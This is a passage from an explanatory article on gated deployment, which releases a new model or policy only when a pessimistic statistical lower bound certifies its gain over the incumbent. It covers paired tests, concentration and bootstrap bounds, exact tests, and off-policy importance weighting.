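# Gated deployment: releasing a new model or policy only when its improvement is statistically certified

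## What does it mean to certify an improvement before release?

Gated deployment is a way of deciding when a new version of an automated system should replace the one in use. A team compares the two versions on data, computes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the improvement, and releases the new version only if that estimate exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. The system may be a predictive model, such as a spam filter or a credit score, or a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, often at random with known probabilities. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gave an early version of the idea for policies, and *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) uses the phrase "gated deployment" as a section heading.

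Suppose a company retrains its spam filter each month on recent mail. The current filter is the incumbent, and the newly trained one is the candidate. Each has a true accuracy, which is the share of messages it would classify correctly across all mail of the kind the company receives. The true gain, D, is the candidate's true accuracy minus the incumbent's. The company can't observe D directly, so it runs both filters on a sample of labelled messages and subtracts the incumbent's accuracy on the sample from the candidate's to get the estimated gain, D̂.

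Suppose the sample holds 1,000 messages and the candidate gets six more of them right than the incumbent, so D̂ is 0.6 percentage points. The filters disagree on 76 messages, with the candidate alone right on 41 and the incumbent alone right on 35. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the candidate would still come out six or more ahead about 28% of the time. So a positive estimate is compatible with a true gain of zero, or with a loss.

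*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often classifiers for tabular data that score higher on validation data are not real improvements. The study ran nearly 10,000 update decisions on five collections of tasks, accepted every update that raised the validation score at all, and then scored the accepted updates on data set aside from the start. Depending on the collection, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were no better than the model they replaced. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above two points. On one task, kidney disease in a health survey, all 133 accepted updates were false improvements. Chance in the sample does not explain all of this, because the procedure also picked each update as the best of many configurations (173 for two-class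 tasks) on the same validation data, which inflates the winner's score. A single candidate fixed in advance would be a false improvement somewhat less often.

### The lower confidence bound and its guarantee

A gate works with a lower confidence bound, L, in place of D̂. This is a number computed from the data that exceeds the true gain with probability at most α:

P(L > D) ≤ α

Here α is a small error rate that the team picks before it looks at any results. It is 0.05 in most of what follows, though how strict it ought to be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. When the errors in the estimate follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the bound takes the form

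L = D̂ − zσ

where σ is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in D̂, and z is a multiplier that grows as α shrinks (1.645 at α = 0.05). Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use a bound of this form and adopt a new policy only if L is above zero. For the spam filter the standard error is about 0.87 points, so L is 0.6 − 1.645 × 0.87, or roughly −0.8 points. The incumbent stays.

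Suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so that D ≤ 0. The gate releases it only if L > 0, which implies L > D. Because L exceeds D with probability at most α, the gate releases such a candidate with probability at most α, however bad the candidate is.

That probability describes the procedure over repeated use. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule for action that would limit how often errors occur in the long run. Neyman called this "inductive behavior". If the company ran its gate month after month on fresh samples, and every candidate were worthless, it would release at most about one in twenty. Once April's filter has passed, however, it either is better or it isn't, and the guarantee does not mean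 it has a 95% chance of being better. This mistake is common. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statisticians, and found that people often read a confidence interval as a statement of where the true value probably lies.

A guarantee of this type does not hold conditionally on release, as Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) point out in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Overlooking this matters more in practice than the previous misreading. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates have a true gain of exactly zero, and the other ten are real improvements that the gate catches half the time. At α = 0.05, the gate releases about 4.5 of the candidates with no gain and five of the real improvements. Nearly half of the releases then have no gain, even though the guarantee held. The false-improvement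 rates in Sunaryono's study are shares of accepted updates, so α does not limit them. A team whose candidates mostly have no gain should expect many of its certified releases to have none either.

The data also limit the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues note that any such procedure must assume that the future resembles the past, and that the stated probabilities are only approximate when it does not. Zhang and colleagues exclude from their guarantee individual predictions, later shifts in the data, and any slice (a group of users, tasks or inputs that the team scores separately) that the team did not define.

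### Three rules that are easily confused

The threshold need not be zero. A team might accept a slightly less accurate spam filter because it costs a tenth as much to run. The largest loss the team will tolerate on a metric is the non-inferiority margin, ε, and the gate then requires L to exceed −ε. The term comes from drug trials designed to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. For these trials, the European Medicines Agency asks that the whole confidence interval lie on the positive side of the margin, and that the margin be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds. Public consultation on the agency's proposed replacement text, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), closed in May 2026. Other teams set the threshold above zero. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulates a production rule under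 which a new model must beat the current one by at least two points with 95% confidence.

Whatever the threshold, a team can compare the evidence with it in more than one way, and Zhang and colleagues separate three rules that sound much alike in a release meeting:

- The point-estimate rule releases if D̂ ≥ −ε.
- The no-detected-harm rule releases if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε, so it blocks a candidate only when even an optimistic estimate falls below the tolerance.
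- The lower-bound rule releases if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

Their worked example has a harmful candidate, with a true gain of −0.20 against a tolerance of 0.05. The standard error is 0.10 and z is 1.645. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if D̂ + 0.1645 is at least −0.05, which means any estimate of −0.2145 or higher. Since the estimates are centered on −0.20, the probability of release is about 0.558. The lower-bound rule requires an estimate of at least +0.1145, which is more than three standard errors above the true gain, so the probability of release is about 0.00083.

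The table uses the same normal model to give each rule's probability of release when the data are noisier and when the candidate is good. The tolerance stays at 0.05.

| Rule | True gain −0.20, standard error 0.10 | True gain −0.20, standard error 0.20 | True gain +0.20, standard error 0.10 | True gain +0.20, standard error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.067 | 0.227 | 0.994 | 0.894 |
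| No detected harm | 0.558 | 0.815 | above 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Lower bound | 0.00083 | 0.0083 | 0.804 | 0.346 |

Doubling the standard error lowers the no-detected-harm rule's bar from −0.2145 to −0.379, so the harmful candidate now passes four times in five. A team that wanted its release approved under this rule would do best to test on as few examples as possible. The lower-bound rule's bar rises from +0.1145 to +0.279. The harmful candidate's chance of passing this rule also rises, because large errors in the estimate become more common, but it can never exceed α. The good candidate's chance of release falls from 0.80 to 0.35. If the data were so noisy that they carried no information, the no-detected-harm rule would release 95% of all candidates and the lower-bound rule 5%, whatever their quality.

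The no-detected-harm rule, which releases a candidate when a hypothesis test finds no significant regression, seldom blocks one that is within the tolerance. But it doesn't control how often harmful candidates are released, because a test that fails to find harm may have been too small to find it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a harder case in which the candidate's true loss was 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02, and the test had 512 items. Over 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule released the candidate 92.7% of the time, the point-estimate rule 41.2%, and an exact test built on the logic of the lower bound 2.9%.

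A gate in commercial use can behave more like a point-estimate rule than its statistical machinery suggests. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm applies to systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The software estimates the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the incumbent's. In the stricter of its two settings, it blocks the candidate or sends it to human review if that probability is 0.40 or higher. This amounts to a lower-bound rule with α at about 0.40. In simulations with 20 to 200 test cases, the stricter setting released candidates that were five points worse 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a point-estimate rule with the same three-point tolerance. The looser setting, with a cut-off of 0.50, nearly reproduces the point-estimate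 rule and released these candidates 30% to 44% of the time.

### Two errors, and the data that decide between them

A gate can fail in two ways. It makes a false release when it passes a candidate that is not better than the incumbent or, if the team has set a margin, one that is worse by more than the margin. It delays an improvement when it rejects a better candidate or holds it back until more data come in. The guarantee covers only false releases. The risk of delaying an improvement depends on the gate's power, which is the probability that it passes a candidate that should pass. Power depends on the size of the true gain and the amount of data the team has.

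Certifying a small gain takes a lot of data. If the new spam filter really is 0.6 points better and the two filters keep disagreeing at the same rate, the company needs about 5,700 labelled messages before the lower bound reaches zero in a typical sample. With that many messages, the power, or the chance of certifying the improvement, is only 50%. Raising it to 80% takes about 13,000 messages, thirteen times the original sample.

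Sunaryono's study measures this tradeoff on real datasets. Its gate accepted an update only if a low quantile of the estimated gain, obtained by resampling the test results, exceeded half a point. (Sunaryono treats that quantile as a decision score and does not claim it is a strict confidence bound.) In every collection, false improvements fell to 1.7% or less of accepted updates. But the gate kept only 34% to 80% of the updates that truly gained more than half a point and that a rule accepting any positive estimated gain would have deployed.

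Waiting for more data is sometimes the right response to an inconclusive test. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender whose incumbent credit score is based on a long history, while the candidate uses a new data source and has only a small but growing dataset to learn from. At each review, the lender can switch to the candidate, discard it for good, or continue collecting data. Rules based only on the current estimate tend to discard promising candidates early, when the estimates are noisiest. But continuing means paying for data collection and retraining, and it delays the benefits of a better model. A candidate that improves slowly may not be worth the wait, even if it would eventually overtake the incumbent.

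All the calculations so far assume that the test data were not used to produce the candidate. To ensure this, a team withholds a certification set from development and uses it only for the release decision. Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of their data to search for a promising policy and reserved the other four fifths for a single test of the policy they found. Machine learning usually devotes most of the data to training, but they reserved most of theirs for the test because establishing a lower bound requires so much evidence.

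### Keeping the incumbent

The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns either a new policy or, when a candidate fails, the message "No Solution Found". A team with a system already in service can then keep running it and try again later, without users noticing anything. If the test could only accept a candidate or crash, the team would be under pressure to accept.

The fallback also matters to the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues insist on returning the exact incumbent, the same stored model, because its gain over itself is zero by definition and needs no noisy test. A refusal therefore can never be a false release. When a system generates text at random, two runs of the same model can earn different scores, so they advise reusing the incumbent's saved outputs in the comparison. In their small trial with networks that read handwritten digits, they had only 35 to 37 certification images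 per digit and set a tolerance of three points. Every proposed update failed, and the incumbent stayed in all five runs. The same happened in a follow-up where further training had raised average accuracy.

Rejecting a candidate does not recover the cost of building it. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) works this out for network intrusion detection, where the standard loop retrains the detector at each alarm about changing traffic and always deploys the result. With a gate, the loop still retrains and pays for labels and computing, but the gate decides whether the new detector replaces the old one. The threshold should therefore reflect only the cost of deployment, because the training cost is already spent. If the old detector stays, a later batch of traffic can prompt a new proposal.

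A gate can also fall back to the incumbent on only some cases. Sawarni and colleagues let a candidate policy abstain where the evidence is weak, use the incumbent's choice in those cases, and then test the combined policy at the gate. The evidence must therefore show an improvement only where the candidate departs from existing practice. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions at an error level of 0.05, the method returned a policy worse than the incumbent no more than 5% of the time. With about 1,000 observations or more, it also found real improvements more often than the methods they compared it with.

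Falling back to the incumbent does not guarantee that the incumbent is any good. D measures only the difference between the candidate and the incumbent, so a filter trained on last year's spam may keep getting worse while every candidate fails certification because there is too little data.

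## How is the lower confidence bound computed, and how much does the choice matter?

A team can compute a lower confidence bound from the same test results in several ways, and the choice can reverse the release decision. Suppose a certification set has 2,000 items and each answer is scored right or wrong. Only the candidate is right on 120 items, and only the incumbent is right on 80. The models are both right or both wrong on the other 1,800. The estimated gain is 40/2,000, or 2 percentage points. At α = 0.05, the formulas below give lower bounds from −3.5 to +0.8 percentage points. All of them require the team to have fixed the candidate before the test, and most also require the items to be independent draws from the population the team cares about.

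### Scoring both models on the same items

Each bound starts from the paired difference, which is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same item. Here it is +1 on 120 items, −1 on 80 and 0 on the rest. If A is the candidate's score on an item and B the incumbent's, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same items, as most pairs of models do. If the team tested each model on a separate set of items, the covariance would be zero and the variance larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the variance reduction from using the same items "free", since it requires no extra data.

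Suppose the two models have accuracies of 70% and 68%, with both right on 1,280 of the 2,000 items and both wrong on 520. The separate variances are 0.2100 and 0.2176, which sum to 0.4276. The covariance is 0.64 − 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.164, and subtracting it twice leaves 0.0996. This reduces the standard error of the gain from 1.46 points to 0.71 and raises the normal lower bound from −0.4 points, at which the gate would refuse the candidate, to +0.8.

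In this example, an unpaired test would need 4.3 times as many items as a paired one, which is on the high side. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of real language models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. A candidate retrained from the incumbent probably makes many of the same mistakes, so pairing should help more than it would with two unrelated models.

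Randomness in a model's answers adds noise, which a team can reduce by averaging several answers to each question. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and questions spread evenly from easy to hard, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Repeats can cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Repeated answers to the same question also don't count as extra items.

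Related questions cause a similar problem. The reading-comprehension benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions that share a passage, the standard error was about three times the naive one. With any formula that assumes the questions are independent, a gate's margin would be about a third of the proper size.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

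Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives the simplest bound with a guarantee at every sample size:

L = D̂ − W √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

Here n is the number of items and W is the width of the range in which a paired difference can fall. For scores between 0 and 1, the difference runs from −1 to +1, so W is 2. The formula assumes only that the items are independent and the range is known. In the example, the margin is 2 × √(2.996/4,000), or 5.5 points, so L is −3.5 points and the gate blocks the release. With the same observed gain, L would reach zero at about 15,000 items.

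The bound is loose because it ignores how much the differences vary. It has to cover the worst case, in which the models disagree on every item and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. Here the models disagree on a tenth of the items and the standard deviation is 0.32. Allowing for the worst-case standard deviation makes the margin about 3.2 times wider, and a cautious allowance for the tail of the distribution widens it by another factor of 1.5.

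Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate just over its tolerance. A Hoeffding gate released this harmful candidate 0.36% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the exact test and a permitted 5%. But the Hoeffding gate would also reject more good candidates. In the same set-up, a candidate with a true gain of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.02 would pass the exact test about 96% of the time and the Hoeffding gate about 82%.

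Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the worst-case variance with the variance in the sample. For paired differences with sample standard deviation s, their bound is

L = D̂ − s √(2 ln(2/α) / n) − 7W ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

The middle term is 1.92 points in the example and the last term is 0.86, so L is 2 − 2.78, or about −0.8 points. The release is still blocked, but about 3,300 items would now be enough to pass. The last term is needed because the variance isn't known in advance. It shrinks quickly as n grows, but on small test sets it is the larger of the two terms. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, computed 95% intervals for samples of 30 scores that could each be 0, ½ or 1. The average width was 0.847 for empirical Bernstein and 0.470 for Hoeffding.

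Both formulas contain W, which makes them nearly useless when extreme scores are possible but rare. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from a simulated driving task, where scores are multiplied by importance weights (ratios of action probabilities). The scores could in principle reach about 10^9.4, but the largest among 100,000 was around 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's lower bound was −5,831,000 and empirical Bernstein's was −129,703. Cutting off high scores at a threshold before applying empirical Bernstein raised the bound to 0.154. The lower bound stays valid because cutting off high scores can only reduce the mean.

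The same trick fails at the low end of the range, because very low scores pull the true mean down even when the sample contains none of them. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) restates Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that if a test keeps its error rate at α for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most α. At α = 5%, a gate using such a test would do no better than one that ignored the data and released 5% of candidates at random. To do better, the team must know something beyond the data, such as the lowest score an item can receive.

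### The normal bound, Student's t and the bootstrap

The most common choice is the normal bound used for the spam filter. For paired differences the standard error is s / √n, so the bound is

L = D̂ − z s / √n

With s = 0.316 and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.706 points, the margin is 1.16 and L is +0.84, so the gate releases the candidate. Student's t uses a slightly larger multiplier than z to allow for the error in s. With 20 items the multiplier is 1.729 instead of 1.645, but with 2,000 the two differ by less than 0.001.

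The normal approximation becomes accurate as n grows, but how fast depends on the data, and the formula doesn't show when n is too small. Suppose a candidate scores 0.01 higher than the incumbent on 98% of items but fails completely on the other 2%, scoring 1.00 lower. Its true gain is about −1 point. A test set of 100 items has a 13% chance of containing none of the failures. Every paired difference is then +0.01, s is zero, and both the normal and the t bound equal +1 point. A gate using either bound would therefore falsely release this candidate 13% of the time, although the nominal error rate is 5%. On the same failure-free sample, the empirical Bernstein bound is about −16 points and the Hoeffding bound about −23, so a gate using either of these would block the release.

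Larger samples reduce this problem slowly. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) examined 1,664 telephone repair times, most of them short and a few very long. A 95% t interval should lie entirely below the true mean 2.5% of the time, but for these data it did so 3.5% of the time. Reducing that excess to 0.25 percentage points, a tenth of the nominal rate, would take about 16 times as many observations. The opposite skew matters for a gate. If a candidate brings many small gains and a few large losses, the lower bound is above the true mean improvement too often.

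The bootstrap estimates the shape of the error distribution from the data. A program draws n items at random from the test set, with replacement, computes their mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the 5th percentile of these means as L. Hesterberg finds that its intervals are too narrow in small samples, and it makes only about a third of the correction needed for skewed data.

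The BCa version (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses an adjusted percentile:

Φ(z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)))

Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentile. The correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled means that fall below the original mean, and the correction a is an estimate of skewness, computed by leaving out one item at a time. If both are zero, the formula returns the ordinary 5th percentile. In the 2,000-item example both are small, and BCa gives about +0.8 points, like the normal bound. BCa still doesn't correct for bootstrap intervals being too narrow in small samples. Resampling also can't produce a failure that isn't in the sample, so a gate using BCa would also release the candidate with the 2% rate of total failures.

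The number of resamples also affects the bound. Thomas and colleagues used 2,000, but Hesterberg calculates that about 15,000 are needed for the random draws to have only a small effect on a 2.5% tail. With fewer, two analysts with the same data could reach opposite decisions on a borderline candidate.

Thomas and colleagues compared three of these bounds in a simulation. They drew samples of between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a long upper tail (shape 2, scale 50), computed 95% lower bounds on the mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. Their concentration bound, a form of empirical Bernstein that cuts off large values, never exceeded the true mean. The t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples, and this error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

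BCa looks like the best choice on this evidence because it uses the whole permitted error rate and so gives the highest bounds, but the long tail here consists of large values, which do little harm to a lower bound. A sample that includes very large values has a high mean but also a high standard deviation, which brings the t bound back down. If the long tail were on the side of losses, the t bound would err too often instead of too rarely. Thomas and colleagues warn that both the t bound and BCa can exceed the stated error rate for some distributions, and they call a procedure that relies on either one "semi-safe", though they add that BCa is reliable enough to be commonplace in medical research.

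### Testing only the disagreements

When scores are simply right or wrong, a team can avoid the normal approximation. The 1,800 items on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. If the true gain is zero, the 200 disagreements are again fair coin tosses, and the one-sided p-value is the probability that the candidate wins at least 120 of them:

p = P(Binomial(200, ½) ≥ 120) ≈ 0.003

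This is the exact version of McNemar's test, and the gate releases the candidate because p is below 0.05. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which compares ways for language models to exchange information without text, uses this version because some of its disagreement counts are small.

The count of disagreements matters more than the size of the test set. Suppose the models disagree on only three of the 2,000 items and the candidate wins all three. The normal bound is then just above zero, so the gate would release the candidate. But if each model were equally likely to win a disagreement, the candidate would win all three one time in eight. The exact p-value is therefore 0.125, and a gate using the exact test would not release the candidate.

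The exact test is somewhat conservative because the number of wins must be a whole number. With 200 disagreements, the candidate needs at least 113 wins, and a candidate with no true gain gets that many about 3.8% of the time, below the permitted 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test overly conservative and the usual approximate versions too likely to exceed their stated error rate. They recommend the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The mid-p test does not guarantee the error limit, so a team that has promised a strict limit on false releases should keep the exact test.

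A second limitation is that the team can treat each disagreement as a fair coin flip only when the threshold is zero. If the team tolerates a loss of ε, a candidate whose true loss is exactly ε wins a disagreement with probability ½ − ε/(2q), where q is the true rate of disagreement. The team doesn't know q, so it can't look up the answer in a binomial table.

### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

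Teams used to have to choose between a guarantee that holds at every sample size and a margin as narrow as the one from the normal approximation. Recent work has largely removed that choice for scores with a known range. Norbert Gaffke proposed a test for the mean in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid at every sample size. Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026.

The lower bound from Gaffke's test resembles a bootstrap with one imaginary item added, which has the worst possible score and accounts for failures the sample may have missed. The test repeatedly gives all n + 1 items random weights that add up to 1, then takes the 5th percentile of the weighted averages. For the candidate with the rare total failures, a sample without any failures would give a bound of about −2 points, so the gate would block its release.

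In the 2,000-item example, the Gaffke bound is about +0.8 points. When paired differences can only be −1, 0 or +1, the Gaffke bound is above zero in exactly the cases where the exact test has p below α, so the two gates make the same decisions at a threshold of zero. The Gaffke bound works just as well with any other threshold, so it avoids the exact test's restriction. The table compares the results for the example, and its third column gives the number of items at which each method would first release the candidate if the rates of disagreement stayed the same.

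| Method | Result on 2,000 items | Items needed | Decision on 2,000 items | Valid at every sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −3.5 points | 15,000 | Refuse | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | −0.8 points | 3,300 | Refuse | Yes |
| Normal, t or BCa bootstrap | about +0.8 points | 700 | Release | No |
| Exact test on disagreements | p ≈ 0.003 | 800 | Release | Yes |
| Gaffke | about +0.8 points | 800 | Release | Yes |

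*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proved that the Gaffke interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval in large samples. In the paper's simulations, it was the narrowest of the valid intervals tested. The paper also showed that the Gaffke interval can be improved slightly, though the improvement hardly matters in practice. In Abraham's comparison, which used samples of 30 scores with three possible values, the Student's t interval was on average only 6% narrower than Gaffke's. But the t interval's coverage, which should have been 95%, fell to 31% for the least favorable distribution, while Gaffke's never fell below 95%. Abraham's software computes the Gaffke interval in under a millisecond.

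The main condition is that the items must be independent. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) relaxes this condition with a method based on betting. To test whether the true mean could be as low as some value m, the method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each item in turn that its score will be above m. If the true mean is m or less, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of finishing with at least 1/α dollars is at most α. Finishing with that much is therefore evidence that the true mean is higher than m. The lower bound is the smallest m that the test does not reject.

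Earlier betting intervals stayed wider than the normal interval however large the sample. *STaR-Bets* (2025) narrowed the gap, and Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas closed it. Their method is valid even if the spread of later scores depends on earlier ones, as long as the expected score stays the same. Its interval is about as narrow as Gaffke's, and narrower if the analyst draws a random number to set the final threshold. The random draw is unattractive for a release gate because a team with a borderline candidate would be tempted to draw again.

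The methods can disagree on the same data, so a team has to choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try each method until the candidate passes, and the chance of approving a candidate that isn't an improvement could exceed the stated α.

### Small language-model evaluations

Many tests of language models have far fewer than 2,000 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point to specialized benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions, where expert answers are expensive. In their simulations of a single model's accuracy, normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the normal interval shrinks to zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its accuracy.

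They recommend the Wilson interval, an adjusted normal interval for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, and they consider the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval wider than necessary. That advice suits reporting better than gating, because a gate's guarantee has to hold whatever the true gain is. Their simulations drew the true accuracy at random and averaged the coverage over the draws, so an interval can do well on average and still fail for particular values. In Abraham's comparison, a standard Bayesian interval had zero coverage for at least one distribution. The Gaffke interval, which equals the exact one for right-or-wrong scores, does not have this problem.

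No choice of bound makes up for very little data. At α = 0.05, a candidate can't pass the exact test with fewer than five disagreements, since even four wins out of four happen by chance one time in 16. On a 20-question test, the candidate would have to answer at least five more questions correctly than the incumbent, an observed gain of 25 percentage points.

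## How can a policy be certified before it has ever been used?

A team can score two spam filters on the same labelled messages because the labels don't depend on the filter. A policy that chooses actions has no such test set, because the log records only the outcome of the action the incumbent policy took. If a website showed a visitor ad A and the visitor didn't click, nobody knows whether that visitor would have clicked on ad B. The log's average therefore gives the incumbent's click rate, not that of the candidate policy. The team could try the candidate on some live traffic, but that would expose users to an uncertified policy.

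Many policies choose at random with known probabilities, so the data they collect can be used to estimate how a different policy would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation. For example, if the incumbent shows B to a randomly chosen tenth of visitors, those visitors are a fair sample of everyone, and their clicks show how B would do if the site used it more often.

### Reweighting the log

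The standard method gives each logged visit an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the incumbent's:

w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

Here x is the site's information about the visitor, a is the logged action, π is the candidate and π₀ is the incumbent. The candidate's estimated score is the average of w × r over all n visits, where r is the score of the visit (1 for a click, 0 otherwise).

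Suppose the incumbent shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the candidate shows each with probability 0.5. Visitors click on A 4% of the time and on B 6%. The incumbent's true click rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6% = 4.2%, and the candidate's is 5%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. A visit where the incumbent showed A has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, because the candidate would show A less often. A visit where the incumbent showed B has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

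The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over repeated logs. For a visitor of type x, the incumbent takes action a with probability π₀(a|x), so the expected value of w × r is

Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a)

where r(x, a) is the average score of action a for such visitors. The incumbent's probabilities cancel and leave the candidate's expected score. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.9 × 0.556 × 4% + 0.1 × 5 × 6% = 2% + 3% = 5%.

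The team needs to know the gain to make a release decision, and it can estimate the gain directly by averaging (w − 1) × r. A click on A then contributes −0.444, a click on B contributes +4, and a visit without a click contributes nothing. In 10,000 visits the team would expect 360 clicks on A and 60 on B, which gives (60 × 4 − 360 × 0.444)/10,000, or 0.8 points. The variance of one visit's contribution is 0.036 × 0.444² + 0.006 × 4² − 0.008² = 0.103, so its standard deviation is 0.321. The standard error is 0.32 points after 10,000 visits and 0.72 points after 2,000.

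At α = 0.05, the normal lower bound in a typical sample of 10,000 visits is 0.8 − 1.645 × 0.32, or about +0.27 points, so the gate releases the candidate. With 2,000 visits, the bound is about −0.38 points, so the incumbent stays. The gate's power is roughly 80% with 10,000 visits and 30% with 2,000.

A live test that split 10,000 visits evenly between the two policies would have a standard error of about 0.42 points, compared with 0.32 for the estimate from the log. The log gives a more precise estimate because each logged visit provides information about both policies, while each visit in a simple live test provides information about only one. This advantage disappears when the policies differ more.

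### Missing overlap and wrong probabilities

If the incumbent always shows A, the log has no information about B. Every weight is then 0.5, and the estimate of the candidate's click rate is 2% instead of 5%, as if nobody would ever click on B. Thomas and colleagues prove in their paper on off-policy evaluation that this error can only make the estimate too low when scores can't be negative. The untried actions could only have added to the candidate's total, so a lower bound on its performance stays valid. Missing overlap may therefore delay an improvement, but it won't cause a false release.

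The condition on scores matters because leaving out an action that can lead to a negative score, such as a refund or some other loss, can make the candidate look better than it is. The usual remedy is to shift and rescale all scores so that the worst possible outcome is zero, as Thomas and colleagues do. An untried action then counts as if it had led to that outcome.

Errors in the recorded probabilities are more dangerous. Suppose the log gives B a probability of 0.1, but a software fault made the site show B on 20% of visits. The estimate for the candidate would average 7.8%, well above the true 5%. A confidence bound doesn't account for this kind of error, and more data would only tighten the bound around the wrong number. The weights are easy to check, because they should average about 1 over a large log. Here they would average 1.44, and in the case where the incumbent never shows B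 they average 0.5.

### A few visits can dominate the estimate

Even with correct probabilities, a few heavily weighted visits may determine most of the result. In the ad example, 60 clicks on B provide three fifths of the candidate's estimated score. Statisticians measure this concentration with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The 10,000 visits in the example have an effective sample size of 3,600. If the incumbent had shown B only 1% of the time, the weight on B would be 50 and the effective sample size about 400. It would then take about 41,000 visits, rather than about 4,400, for the normal bound to reach zero in a typical sample, even though the true gain would be slightly larger.

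The problem grows quickly when a policy makes a series of decisions for the same user. The logged series of actions and rewards is called a trajectory, and its weight is the product of its decisions' weights. A weight of 3 at each of 20 decisions gives a trajectory weight of about 3.5 billion. This is why possible scores in Mountain Car, the simulated driving task in the last section, could reach the billions when the average was below 1. Most logs contain none of the trajectories with huge weights, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. For a gate, this mostly reduces power, the chance of certifying a real improvement, because the long tail is on the side of gains.

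One way to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't have affected it. The estimate stays unbiased, and Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* that they used this version in most of their applications at Adobe. Another way is to cut off very large weighted scores, which greatly raised the lower bound in the driving task. The cut-off has to be chosen independently of the data used for the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and computed the bound on the rest.

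A third method divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This self-normalized estimate can't leave the range of the scores, and it usually varies less, but it is slightly biased. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues derived a lower bound for it in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020). The bound shrinks the estimate by a factor that depends on how far the two policies differ. It was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real datasets, and choosing the policy with the highest bound yielded better policies. Their proof covers only single decisions in which exactly one action is right, as in classification.

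The team can also plan the log with later tests in mind. Theocharous and colleagues worked with offers on two banks' websites, where a policy that picked offers at random handled 10% of visits in one campaign and about 6% in the other. With 12 offers and a uniformly random log, a candidate that shows its favorite offer 90% of the time has a largest weight of only 10.8. As the researchers made the candidate itself more random, the bounds became tighter but the candidate became worse. Random logging also means that some visitors see an offer that the bank has reason to think is not the best one.

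### How High Confidence Policy Improvement picks its candidate

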